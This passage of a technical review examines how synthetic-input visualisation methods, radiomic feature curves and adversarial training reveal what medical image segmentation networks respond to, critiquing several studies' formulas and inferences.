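The whole tumour includes the swelling around it (oedema), the core excludes the swelling, and the enhancing part is the tissue that brightens after an injection of contrast agent. The networks perform well enough to have learned something about tumours, though they were not meant to match the best of their time. SimUnet is clearly weakest on the enhancing part.

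Besides the L2 penalty, their ascent on internal filters used total variation, jitter, rotation and a style term. The style term compares the synthetic input $x$ with a template $s$, the average of the input images:

$$L(x,s) = \sum_{i,j} \left[ k(x_i,x_j) - 2k(x_i,s_j) + k(s_i,s_j) \right], \qquad k(u,v) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u-v \rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The function $k$ is 1 for two identical samples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If $x$ and $s$ each consist of a single sample, $L$ is 0 when the samples are equal, 0.79 when they are a distance $\sigma$ apart, and close to 2 when they are very different. $L$ is therefore a measure of distance, and an ascent that should move towards the template has to subtract it:

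$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left( \Phi_{k,l}(x) - \zeta R_{TV}(x) - \gamma L(x,s) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2 \right).$$

Both the preprint and the journal version print $+\gamma L$ instead, which would reward the image for being unlike the template. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the accompanying text describes minimising the distance, and the images became more like a brain as the style coefficient grew. The formula comes from *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which also minimises it.

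The total-variation formula printed in both versions also has a problem, because it adds the differences between neighbouring pixels without taking absolute values or squares. On the strip 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 the differences are 1, −1, 1, −1, which add up to zero, so the formula would not penalise stripes. Raising this coefficient did smooth the images, so the code presumably used the standard version. *BioExp*, the toolbox that Kori and Natekar maintain, doesn't settle either point, because its activation maximisation example uses rotation and an L1 penalty on absolute pixel values, with no style term.

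It is also unclear what samples the brain-tumour version of the style term uses, because the paper does not define them. Li and his co-authors use a classifier's activations at each position of an image, and they point out that the comparison then ignores where things are. If the brain-tumour version used single pixels, shuffling the template's pixels would not change the term, so it could hardly favour the outline of a brain. The brain-like results suggest that the samples preserved some of the layout, as whole rows or patches would.

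### What each setting changed

Natekar and colleagues varied the three main settings one at a time:

| Setting | Values tried | Usual value | Effect of increasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jitter | 0, 1, 6, 12 and 20 pixels | about 8 pixels | Less high-frequency noise, clearer shapes |
| Total variation, $\zeta$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$ | about $10^{-5}$ | Smoother image, with shapes and boundaries preserved |
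| Style, $\gamma$ | $10^{-2}$ to 10 | about $10^{-2}$ | Closer to an ellipse resembling a brain |

They also rotated the image by about 10 degrees and set $\lambda$ to about $10^{-4}$. Jitter had the largest effect, and two or three pixels of it were enough to make shapes visible.

The coefficients don't indicate how much each term matters, because the terms differ greatly in size. A four-channel slice of 240 by 240 pixels has 230,400 values. If each has a magnitude of 1, the L2 penalty is about 23. If neighbouring values differ by 0.1 on average, the total-variation penalty is about 0.5. The filter's response could be larger or smaller than either.

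As $\gamma$ increased, the image looked more like a brain even though the filter and its weights stayed the same, so the added resemblance came from the style term's template. Someone who saw only the final image, with a bright patch inside a brain-shaped outline, might conclude that the filter responds to tumours in their anatomical setting, but the average scan supplied that setting.

The usual value of $\gamma$ was the lowest of those tried, so the template probably contributed less to the main images than to the most brain-like ones. It is hard to say how much less, because the series did not include a style coefficient of zero. The paper's main comparison doesn't isolate the template's effect either, because it compares images made with no regularisers to images made with all of them. A useful control would be to run the same ascent without the filter's response in the objective. Any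 outline or patch that still appeared would have to come from the regularisers or the starting noise.

With the regularisers on, Natekar and colleagues saw distinct shapes and textures instead of noise, and suggested that these may represent tumour structures. They cautioned that it was unclear whether the images faithfully reflect what a filter detects. They found the patterns harder to interpret than those from networks trained on everyday photographs, and said that understanding their clinical meaning would require a thorough evaluation with radiologists.

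Miao and Matveev used total variation to visualise a VGG-16 that classifies lung ultrasound images as COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia or healthy. For COVID-19, the ascent brightened the vertical streaks known as B-lines, which doctors also look for. It also brightened the slanting borders of the ultrasound picture, apparently because they resemble B-lines. Because doctors have a name for these streaks, such an image is easier to judge than an unnamed texture in a filter of a brain-tumour network.

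### The same networks on real scans

Natekar and colleagues also examined their filters with Network Dissection, which uses real scans instead of synthetic images. It records a filter's responses over the whole dataset, keeps the strongest 1% and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the scan. The filter counts as a detector for a region that doctors have outlined if the marked area overlaps that region with an IoU above a chosen threshold.

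All three networks had filters that matched parts of the tumour. One filter in ResUnet marked the whole tumour and another marked the oedema. A third followed the white and grey matter, for which the networks had never received labels. These marked areas are better evidence about the filters than the synthetic inputs are, because anyone can compare a marked area with a doctor's outline.

Some of the agreement may still come from the procedure. Before computing the overlap, the researchers removed isolated specks and kept only the largest connected area inside the brain, which makes almost any mask look more like a single tumour. They chose the 1% cut-off because it gave the best results, by eye and in overlap with the outlines. The example in *BioExp* sets the cut-off at the 85th percentile. For tissues without labels, they judged the match by eye and present examples instead of counting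 how many filters qualify.

Network Dissection shows where a filter responds but not which property of that region it responds to. A filter that marks the whole tumour might respond to its texture, or to high intensity in one of the four kinds of scan. A synthetic input could in principle help to distinguish these, since it has all four channels and the ascent should change the ones that matter to the filter. The researchers proposed relating the two kinds of result but did not do it. Finding both tumour-matching filters and tumour-like synthetic shapes in the same network does not establish that the shapes come from those filters.

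The study's other two experiments concern the networks more than the regularisers. In the first, Grad-CAM heat maps of successive layers shifted from the whole brain to the tumour and then to its parts. DenseUnet and ResUnet located the tumour within the first few layers, while SimUnet did so only in the last few. In the second, the researchers retrained the networks with dropout, which switches off random units, and ran each image through them 100 times. The predictions often varied most where they were wrong.

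### MACO: fixing the spectrum

A penalty has a weight that the user must tune, and too little or too much can spoil the image. MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues, replaces the penalty with a fixed condition. It computes the average magnitude of each wave over many real photographs and gives every synthetic input exactly those magnitudes. The ascent can change only the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[ a\left(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\right) \right], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|,$$

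where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of photographs. The image cannot fill up with fine noise, because the amount of fine detail is fixed in advance. It can still form objects, because phases determine where the waves reinforce one another to make edges and shapes, and people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO also uses random crops and added noise, in place of the dozen or so transformations that earlier work needed.

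One of the few measurements of how much readability lowers the response comes from a test on FlexiViT, a vision transformer. With the crops and the noise, the synthetic inputs reached an average logit of 5.05. The logit rose to 8.18 without the crops and to 11.7 without either, while the images moved further from real photographs of the class. The older Fourier method showed the same trade-off, reaching 3.22 with its transformations and 12.4 without them. In both cases the readable image produced less than half the response of the less natural one, so it is a compromise between what the network responds to and what people expect an image to look like.

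That compromise could hide a fault in the network. Fel and his co-authors acknowledge that a synthetic input may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature, such as a fine pattern the network has wrongly learned to rely on. A medical user might be looking for this kind of feature.

Fixing all the magnitudes in the spectrum also fixes the sum of the squared pixel values, so the image can't simply be blank wherever its pixels don't affect the objective. If the objective is the logit of one pixel with a small receptive field, the ascent may leave structure outside that field that doesn't affect the logit. MACO's transparency map fades out areas that had weak gradients during the ascent, so it should help to hide this structure.

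MACO may also be a poor choice when the ascent starts from a real image. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) tried this on InceptionV1, a classifier, keeping each starting photograph's magnitudes fixed. The results were slightly noisier and lower in contrast than the Fourier method's, and the authors thought MACO was over-constrained in this setting. The same could happen with a scan, since adding a tumour normally changes the magnitudes as well as the phases.

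### VITAL: matching real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) goes further. Instead of maximising the activation, it adjusts the synthetic input until the input's activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a set of real images, usually 50. Like the style term in the brain-tumour study, this method draws on research on artistic style transfer. But VITAL compares activations inside the network, whereas the style term, at least as printed, compares the synthetic input with a single average image.

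VITAL compares distributions by sorting their values and pairing the largest synthetic value with the largest real one, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. Suppose a channel has six positions, and real images typically produce one strong response of 4 and five of 0. If the synthetic input produces 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, one of its 4s is paired with the real 4 and the other two with 0s, so the mean squared error is (16 + 16)/6, or about 5.3. An input that produces one 4 and five 0s has an error of zero, wherever the 4 is. The method therefore penalises repeated patterns unless real images contain them too.

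Matching everything would also copy irrelevant content. If most reference photographs of a bird's beak include grass, the synthetic input would probably include grass too. For internal neurons, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributes to the target neuron. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes a neuron's activation back through the network. Small penalties on total variation and the L2 norm remove leftover noise.

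Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL on five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet50, DenseNet121, ConvNeXt-base and two vision transformers. ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class, compared with 29.4% for MACO and 21.3% for the Fourier method. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised 66.6% of VITAL's images, 12.9% of MACO's and 6.7% of the Fourier images, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. VITAL's images were also easier to understand in tests with people.

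MACO's low scores are hard to reconcile with its original evaluation, in which six other classifiers correctly labelled between 82% and 97% of the images it made from a ResNet. The two evaluations used different ResNet versions, image sizes and optimisers, and the large gap between their results suggests that these details can matter as much as the choice of method.

VITAL's high scores also need careful interpretation, because its reference images already show the class. An image that reproduces the activations of 50 tiger photographs should look like a tiger, both to the network and to CLIP, even if the network identifies tigers by a small part of what the photographs contain. Görgün and colleagues demonstrate this with the agaric, a mushroom. VITAL draws the whole mushroom without relevance scores but leaves out the stem when it uses them, which suggests that ResNet50 relies on the cap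 and its colour. They describe this as a trade-off between an image that people understand and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning. Their main class results use the version without relevance scores.

Internal neurons are a harder test, since there is no class name to guess. For 90 neurons in ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared responses to synthetic images with responses to the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. Images from MACO and the Fourier method produced weaker responses than these photographs on average, although both methods are designed to maximise the response. Images from VITAL produced slightly stronger responses than the photographs.

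Neither MACO nor VITAL has been tried on a segmentation network in these papers, though Görgün and colleagues name medical imaging as a future use. The earlier brain-tumour study suggests it would be worth trying, because its DenseUnet has a DenseNet-121 encoder. On a DenseNet-121 classifier, CLIP recognised 4.9% of the Fourier images and 58.7% of VITAL's. Some of the abstract patterns in the brain-tumour study may therefore reflect the limits of older regularisers on such networks rather than filters that detect something abstract.

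For segmentation, VITAL's main advantage is that it would limit how much of the image can produce a strong response. If real scans activate a tumour channel over 2% of its positions, a synthetic input packed with small lesions would match them poorly. However, the method would not ensure that a lesion had a plausible shape or location, because sorting the activations discards their positions. Görgün and colleagues already see this effect in classifiers, where some of the generated animals have unrealistic structure.

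The choice of reference scans would matter even more than the choice of template did for Natekar and colleagues. If all the scans with tumours came from one hospital, VITAL could reproduce the typical noise of that hospital's scanner even if the network doesn't use it. Relevance scores might filter the noise out, but the picture would then depend on the attribution method correctly identifying what the network uses.

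## Which measurable features change as a tumour network's response grows?

Researchers can measure a synthetic input instead of judging it by eye. In *Towards Interpretability of Segmentation Networks by analyzing DeepDreams*, the liver study mentioned earlier, Couteaux and colleagues tracked properties such as brightness and roundness during the ascent and plotted each as a curve. The study appeared in the workshop volume *Interpretability of Machine Intelligence in Medical Image Computing*, edited by Suzuki, Reyes and Syeda-Mahmood (2019).

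### Radiomic features

The measured properties are radiomic features, numbers that describe an outlined region of a medical scan. *ConRad* (2026), which deals with the uncertainty of such measurements, covers three families. Shape features describe the outline. First-order features describe which intensities occur inside it, regardless of where. Texture features describe how the intensities vary from place to place.

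These are the main features in the liver study:

| Feature | Family | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared intensity | First-order | Typical size of the pixel values | Values 3 and 4 give 3.54 |
| Entropy | First-order | How evenly the pixels spread over different grey levels, in bits | One level gives 0; two equally common levels give 1 |
| GLCM contrast | Texture | Average squared difference between neighbouring pixels | 5, 5, 5, 5 gives 0; 5, 7, 5, 7 gives 4 |
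| Large Dependence Emphasis | Texture | How many neighbours have nearly the same grey level as each pixel | High in smooth regions |
| Sphericity | Shape | Roundness | In two dimensions, a circle gives 1 and a square 0.89 |
| Elongation | Shape | Width divided by length | A circle gives 1; an ellipse twice as long as it is wide gives 0.5 |

GLCM stands for grey-level co-occurrence matrix, a table of how often each pair of grey levels occurs side by side. A falling elongation curve means the region is getting longer and thinner, the opposite of what the name suggests.

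PyRadiomics' *Radiomic Features*, the documentation of a widely used software library, defines sphericity for a region with volume $V$ and surface area $A$ as

$$\text{sphericity} = \frac{\sqrt[3]{36\pi V^2}}{A}.$$

The formula contains no grey values. All the shape features depend only on the outline, which in the liver study is drawn by the network under examination.

### Measuring at every step

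As Couteaux and colleagues point out, nobody can test directly whether a network is sensitive or robust to a feature, because it is rarely possible to alter one feature of an object without altering others. They therefore let gradient ascent choose the alteration and record which features change along the way:

1. Start from an image $X_0$ that contains no tumour, and pick one neuron in the network's output map.
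2. Run the network on the current image $X_j$ to get its predicted mask $M_j$ and the gradient of the neuron's activation $f$.
3. Compute each feature $\phi_k(X_j, M_j)$ from the current image and mask.
4. Take one step of gradient ascent to get the next image, $X_{j+1}$, and return to step 2 until the process converges.

The main example starts from a CT slice of a healthy liver, and the neuron corresponds to one pixel in that slice. As the ascent proceeds, an area labelled as tumour appears in the predicted mask.

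Couteaux and colleagues treat the network as sensitive to a feature that changes along the path and robust to one that stays flat. They assume that the steepest path favours the features that affect the network most. They leave a proof of this assumption, and more rigorous definitions of sensitivity and robustness, to future work.

Each feature is normalised against its values in the validation data so that different features share one scale. A value of 0 is the average for real tumours, and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The normalised curve also shows whether a feature of the synthetic tumour ends up in the range of real ones, which a raw curve would not.

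The ascent uses no regulariser, so the curves can't be a result of smoothness penalties or average scans like those in the brain-tumour study. The researchers used plain encoder-decoder networks and left U-Nets for later work.

### A texture planted in photographs of cats and dogs

The method's main test uses photographs because the researchers could control what the network had to learn from them. They trained seven segmentation networks to outline cats and dogs in images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. In the training images, they marked the animals with a texture of diagonal lines (at 135 degrees) with probability $p$, which differed between networks. The lines are absent at $p = 0$, while at $p = 100\%$ a network can locate the animals from the lines alone.

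They measured each network's reliance on the lines by its Dice score on unmarked test photographs. The more a network relies on the lines, the further its score should fall below that of the network trained without them. They then ran gradient ascent on every network from the same noise image and measured how strongly any part of the result matched a diagonal line.

The two measurements agreed. Networks with $p$ of 20% or less scored close to the baseline on unmarked photographs, and their line measurement did not change during the ascent. Networks with $p$ of 90% or more relied on the lines, and their line measurement rose. The written results describe these two ends of the range, which are also the easiest to tell apart.

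This test has a known answer, unlike most work on synthetic inputs. However, it uses a conspicuous texture in photographs, and the line measurement covers the whole image, so it does not test features measured inside a predicted tumour.

### Real, synthetic and elongated tumours

In the second experiment, the researchers used LiTS, a public collection of liver CT scans in which tumours appear as dark areas. They compared a network trained on the real tumours with one trained on synthetic tumours, made by darkening random areas of healthy livers. The network trained on real tumours was more sensitive to low intensity, as measured by root mean squared intensity. The researchers concluded that the network trained on synthetic tumours focuses on features other than intensity.

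That result is odd, because the synthetic tumours were made only by darkening areas of the image. Besides the darkness, the network trained on them had little to learn from except the edges and outlines of those areas. It may have learned to detect the edges, or a drop in brightness relative to the surroundings, rather than low brightness itself.

A smaller final darkening may also mean that the network needed less darkening to reach its maximum response. Suppose one network's response is $f = 2a$ and another's is $f = 4a$, where $a$ is the amount of darkening, and both responses level off at 8. With a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent darkens the image by 0.2 per step for the first network and 0.4 for the second, until the responses level off at $a = 4$ and $a = 2$ respectively. The second network is more sensitive and its image darkens faster at first, but comparing only the final values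 of $a$ would wrongly rank the first network as more sensitive.

Root mean squared intensity can also mislead on CT scans, where water has a value of 0 and fat has a negative value, because squaring removes the sign. A region that darkens uniformly from 60 to −60 keeps the same root mean squared intensity. PyRadiomics suggests first adding a constant such as 2,000 to CT values, which would change 60 and −60 to 2,060 and 1,940. Couteaux and colleagues do not mention such a shift.

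A later survey, *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020), reports that the network trained on real tumours was more sensitive to "clinically relevant features". That phrase is broader than the original finding, which concerned intensity.

The researchers trained a third network on synthetic tumours that were all elongated, whereas real liver tumours are mostly round. Its ascent was more sensitive to elongation. This comparison is more convincing than the one on intensity because the researchers deliberately built the difference into the training data, and it then appeared in the curves. Ascent on a single pixel can produce a round blob whatever the network has learned, but all the networks in the study have the same basic design, so this tendency should affect them about equally and can't easily explain why one produced a longer shape.

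### Six features of a liver-tumour network

The last experiment applies the method to a network trained on the real tumours in LiTS, as a user might. The researchers plotted six features, starting from the healthy liver, and discussed five of them:

| Feature | Curve during the ascent | Their reading |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Quickly approaches the normal range | Sensitive |
| Sphericity | Quickly approaches the normal range | Sensitive |
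| GLCM contrast | Stays below the normal range | Robust to heterogeneity |
| Entropy | Stays below the normal range | Robust to heterogeneity |
| Large Dependence Emphasis | Moves rapidly and far out of the normal range | Not robust |

The results suggest that the network responds to flat, dark areas in the liver and depends little on texture, which Couteaux and colleagues note matches their intuition. The low contrast is slightly surprising, since plain gradient ascent tends to fill an image with fine noise, which would raise contrast. Perhaps the noise was weak in this network, or was weaker inside the predicted tumour than around it.

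The last row is hard to reconcile with the two above it. Large Dependence Emphasis is high when most pixels resemble their neighbours, which is also when contrast is low. If it rose out of its normal range, all three curves indicate a region smoother than real tumours. Under the reading rule, the network would then count as robust to heterogeneity according to two features and not robust according to the third.

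Some of these changes could come from the size of the predicted region alone. The starting image has no tumour, so the mask starts empty or nearly empty and then grows. In a uniform square of 3 by 3 pixels, only the central pixel has all eight neighbours inside the region, compared with 87% of the pixels in a uniform square of 30 by 30. Large Dependence Emphasis therefore rises as the square grows, even though the texture doesn't change. Region size also limits entropy, because a region of four pixels can't have more than 2 bits of it.

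Small errors in a region's outline also affect the measured features. *Radiomics in Medical Imaging* (2026), a review of the field, illustrates how moving the boundary changes shape and texture features, and rates texture features as less stable than shape features. *ConRad* adds that a mask drawn by a network may be reliable for one radiomic feature and unreliable for another. Both works cover real scans. A mask drawn on a synthetic input is probably even less reliable, because the network was not trained on such images.

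Sphericity depends entirely on the mask, so its curve describes the shape of the area that the network labels as tumour as one pixel's activation rises. The curve does not show that the network uses roundness to decide whether a dark area is tumour, because a network that labelled every dark pixel as tumour would also produce a round mask if the ascent darkened a round patch.

### What the slope of a curve measures

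Even with a perfect mask, the step from "this feature changed" to "the network uses this feature" needs checking. For a small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of the response $f$, a smooth feature $\phi$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta\phi \approx \eta\,\nabla\phi\cdot\nabla f.$$

The dot product of the two gradients is positive if raising the response also raises the feature, negative if it lowers the feature, and zero if the gradients are at right angles. A flat curve therefore shows only that the gradients were nearly at right angles at the images along this one path.

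A feature that stays constant during gradient ascent is sometimes one the network is robust to. The toy network's first step changes the pixels from 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 to 0.4, 0.7, 0.4, which keeps mean brightness at 0.5. The network is robust to mean brightness, since brightening all three pixels equally leaves the logit unchanged.

In other cases, a feature's curve looks flat even though the response depends on that feature. Let the response be $f = 10a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the brightness of two pixels. The gradient is (10, 1), so ten steps of size 0.01 raise $a$ by 1 and $b$ by 0.1. On a shared plot $b$ looks almost flat, but raising $b$ by 10 has the same effect on the response as raising $a$ by 1.

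Normalising can make this worse. Suppose $a$ has a standard deviation of 1 in real images and $b$ has one of 100. Then $b$ typically moves the response by 100 in those images, and $a$ by only 10. But measured in standard deviations, the ascent has raised $a$ by 1 and $b$ by 0.001. If a feature has weight $w$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its normalised curve rises in proportion to $w/\sigma$, while its influence on real images is proportional to $w\sigma$. A feature that varies widely among real tumours can therefore look flat even if it influences the response most.

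A feature can also rise with the response even though the network does not use it. Suppose the response is the mean brightness of $N$ pixels. Its gradient is $1/N$ at every pixel, so each step brightens all of them equally, and the maximum brightness rises as fast as the mean. But the network does not use the maximum. The strips 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, 0.5, 1 get the same response, although the brightest pixel in the second is twice as bright.

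The curves also follow only one ascent path, so they can miss a feature that the network responds to. For example, a network might respond to the larger of two signals, one for dark lesions and one for bright ones. If the starting image has slightly more of the first, the ascent increases only that signal, and the curve for the second stays flat. Starting from a different liver might reverse the result. The six curves come from a single healthy slice, so they can't rule this out.

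The experiment with cats and dogs partly answers this objection. The researchers measured the strongest match to a diagonal line anywhere in the image. This value could have risen in every network, as maximum brightness does, but it did not rise in the networks that could do without the lines. In this setting, then, the method did not flag a side effect as a feature the network used.

The Dice score on unmarked photographs is less informative about missed dependences. At $p = 20\%$, one marked animal in five carried the lines, and a network could have learned to use them when they were present and other cues when they were not. Such a network would do well on unmarked photographs, but adding the lines could still change its decision. The Dice score therefore can't distinguish it from a network that ignores the lines. Drawing the lines on empty background and checking whether the network labels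 the area as an animal would distinguish the two.

### How flat is flat?

A cure for some of these errors is to compare directions instead of raw changes, and to ask how well an irrelevant feature would do. Jin, Garneau and Fletcher (2023), in *Feature Gradient Flow for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, measure the alignment between a feature and a network's response as

$$S(x) = \left(\frac{\nabla\phi\cdot\nabla f}{\lVert\nabla\phi\rVert\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert}\right)^2,$$

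which is 1 when the gradients lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. They also compute a version that accumulates alignment along a path, following the network's gradient from a scan to the point where its decision changes.

The test used a classifier, not a segmentation network. The classifier uses a CT slice of a head or neck tumour to predict whether the cancer will spread, with a balanced accuracy of 0.68 (0.5 is chance). People had already outlined the tumours, so the features did not depend on a mask produced by the network.

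| Feature | Alignment at the scan | Alignment along the path |
|---|---|---|
| Overall brightness | 0.00082 | 0.00084 |
| Tumour extent | 0.038 | 0.034 |
| Aspect ratio (logarithm) | 0.013 | 0.0041 |
| All three together | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| One random feature | 0.0000036 | 0.0000044 |

Brightness has an alignment of less than 0.001, which corresponds to an angle of more than 88 degrees between the gradients. That alignment is over 200 times that of a random feature, and Jin and colleagues found the difference statistically significant. The random value is about what geometry predicts, since a random direction in an image of 512 by 512 pixels has an average alignment of one divided by the number of pixels, or 0.0000038. In so many dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles, so an angle close to 90 degrees means little without a baseline.

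Comparing alignments with the baseline also resolves the two toy cases, if the pixels belong to an image of that size. In $f = 10a + b$, the alignment of $b$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. This is about 2,600 times the baseline, so the dependence on $b$ is now visible. When the response is mean brightness, the mean has an alignment of 1 and the maximum has an alignment of $1/N$, which is exactly the baseline, even though the raw curves of these two features were indistinguishable.

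The liver study does not compare its features with random ones. Its curves for contrast and entropy could be flatter than those of a random feature or hundreds of times steeper, and the reading would be "robust" either way. Adding a few random features to the plot would be easy, but for segmentation they would have to be measured inside the same changing mask to account for its growth.

Together, the three named features account for only 12% of the classifier's squared gradient at the scan, so most of what affects its output locally lies outside them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to supply the features, which makes alignment less useful if a network relies on something nobody thought to measure. The liver curves have the same limitation.

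### Which readings of the liver network hold up

The finding about texture is the best supported when limited to the claim that the network does not need normal heterogeneity to predict a tumour, at least in this image. The synthetic tumour had less contrast and entropy than real tumours usually have, and the network still labelled it as tumour. This evidence doesn't depend on the slope of any curve. The curves don't show whether adding heterogeneity to a tumour would change the prediction.

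Intensity is a plausible cause of the response because tumours in these scans are dark. But the ascent may have lowered the average intensity, the darkest value and the brightness relative to the surrounding liver together, and the curve does not show which of these the network uses. The case for sphericity is weaker because it depends on the mask, although results from the network trained on elongated tumours suggest that such curves do reflect something about training.

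It is also uncertain how far these findings would repeat with another training run. In the same workshop volume, Fabian Eitel and Kerstin Ritter trained a classifier of Alzheimer's disease ten times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Some widely used attribution methods gave highly inconsistent heat maps between runs. Curves from activation maximisation may be more consistent, but checking this would require training more than one network.

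A more direct test of dependence is to remove a feature and see whether performance drops. *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* (2024) argues for this partly because it is hard to tell from the size of an alignment score how important a feature is. The method alters the test images so that they all have the same value of the feature. In a classifier that separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, equalising the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in the disease, cut balanced accuracy from 0.82 to 0.53, close to guessing. Equalising average brightness left it at 0.81, about the same as equalising a random feature.

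The changes have to keep the images realistic, which plain gradient steps do not ensure. In the same paper's example of a white ellipse on a black background, following the gradient of the aspect ratio pixel by pixel produces an image that no longer looks like an ellipse. The researchers therefore trained a generative model on the data and restricted the changes to images it can produce. A comparable test for the liver network would give real lesions the same brightness or the same texture and measure the change in Dice, using the doctors' fixed outlines rather than the network's own mask to define the tumour.

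## Does adversarial training make the synthetic images recognisable?

Unlike the remedies for noise described so far, which constrain the image, adversarial training changes the network. Researchers introduced it to protect classifiers against attacks, then noticed that gradient ascent on classifiers trained this way produces recognisable images even without a regulariser. For segmentation networks, the evidence comes almost entirely from one small study, and its images are less convincing.

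### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average error small on images $x$ with labels $y$. Adversarial training lets an attacker alter every image first, and minimises the error on the altered images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right].$$

The attacker picks the change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$. An $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change at each pixel separately. An $\ell_2$ limit caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. For a segmentation network, $y$ is the whole mask and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy over all its pixels.

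Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point within the limit and takes a few small steps that raise the error, returning to the limit whenever a step goes past it. Training then updates the weights once to lower the error on the altered images, before the attack starts again on the next batch. The inner loop is therefore gradient ascent on the input, as in activation maximisation, but it maximises the error and tightly limits how much the image can change.

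A toy example shows why adversarial training might clean up the gradient. Suppose tumours in a set of scans come with two signs: a lesion that is 0.5 brighter than its surroundings over 10 pixels, and a faint scanner pattern that adds 0.01 to each of 1,000 other pixels. A network that gives every pixel a weight of 1 gets 5 from the lesion and 10 from the pattern, so gradient ascent on its tumour logit would mostly draw the pattern. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.03 can remove only 0.3 from the lesion's contribution but 30 from the pattern's, turning +10 into −20. Relying on the pattern therefore hurts the network under adversarial training, so it should learn to ignore the pattern, which leaves the lesion in the gradient.

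Real classifiers rely on signs that people can't see. Sandoval-Segura recounts how Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs slightly to push them towards another class, then relabelled them with that class. A typical picture looked like a horse to a person but was labelled "dog". A classifier trained only on these pictures still did well on ordinary photographs.

### What robust classifiers produce

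A network has perceptually aligned gradients if following them changes an image in ways that people find meaningful. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) points out that the term has several meanings. Some authors mean that a single gradient highlights the relevant parts of an image, and others mean that many steps along the gradient produce a recognisable object. Researchers usually judge both by eye.

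In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 classifiers against $\ell_2$ attacks, then used gradient ascent with no regulariser to maximise the activation of single units in the layer before the output. Each unit produced a recognisable pattern, which was the same whether the ascent started from noise or from a photograph. The real test images that activated a unit most strongly contained the same pattern. In an ordinary classifier, the ascent often produced images that looked meaningless or barely differed from the starting image.

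Without a regulariser, the image cannot pick up anything like the template's outline in the brain-tumour study, an advantage that Engstrom and colleagues stress. But adversarial training is also a prior, as they acknowledge in their title. It affects what the network learns, so the images can accurately reflect the adversarially trained network and still be misleading about an ordinary one trained on the same data.

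*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used robust classifiers to generate photographs, fill holes in them and turn horses into zebras. On ImageNet, the generated images had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a network built to generate images. That score rewards images that a standard classifier labels confidently. The images did much worse than BigGAN's on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones as a group, at 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the two measures disagree because their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers as well.

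Part of each picture also came from the random noise where the ascent began. This noise had the same mean and covariance as real photographs of the class, so it already contained typical colours and a rough layout.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect when they used randomised smoothing instead of adversarial training. Randomised smoothing is a defence that averages a classifier's predictions over noisy copies of the image.

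### Four segmentation networks

Sandoval-Segura's four networks, whose 21 classes include background, test whether the effect carries over to segmentation:

- Pre is an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 network with ordinary training.
- RB has a robust backbone, a ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained as an ImageNet classifier against $\ell_2$ attacks. Its pixel-labelling layers then had 20 epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training.
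- AT-50 is a ResNet-50 network with nine epochs of adversarial training on COCO.
- AT-101 is a larger ResNet-101 network with three epochs of the same training.

The training attack for the last two could change each pixel by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels, in three steps of 0.01. The same attack served as the test of robustness on 5,000 COCO images. The table gives the percentage of pixels labelled correctly and the mean IoU over classes (mIoU), also in percent:

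| Measure | Pre | RB | AT-50 | AT-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean images | 91.4 | 82.1 | 88.2 | 82.0 |
| Accuracy, attacked images | 20.5 | 68.4 | 80.4 | 74.5 |
| mIoU, clean images | 60.5 | 19.0 | 32.2 | 6.8 |
| mIoU, attacked images | 2.0 | 7.9 | 15.5 | 4.5 |

Pixel accuracy overstates how well these networks segment images, because background fills much of many photographs. If background covered 80% of the pixels, a network that labelled everything as background would have an accuracy of 80% and an mIoU of 3.8%, from an IoU of 0.8 for background and 0 for the other 20 classes. AT-101's scores are not much higher. Attacks would also not lower an all-background network's scores, so the small drops in AT-101's scores under attack are weak evidence of robustness.

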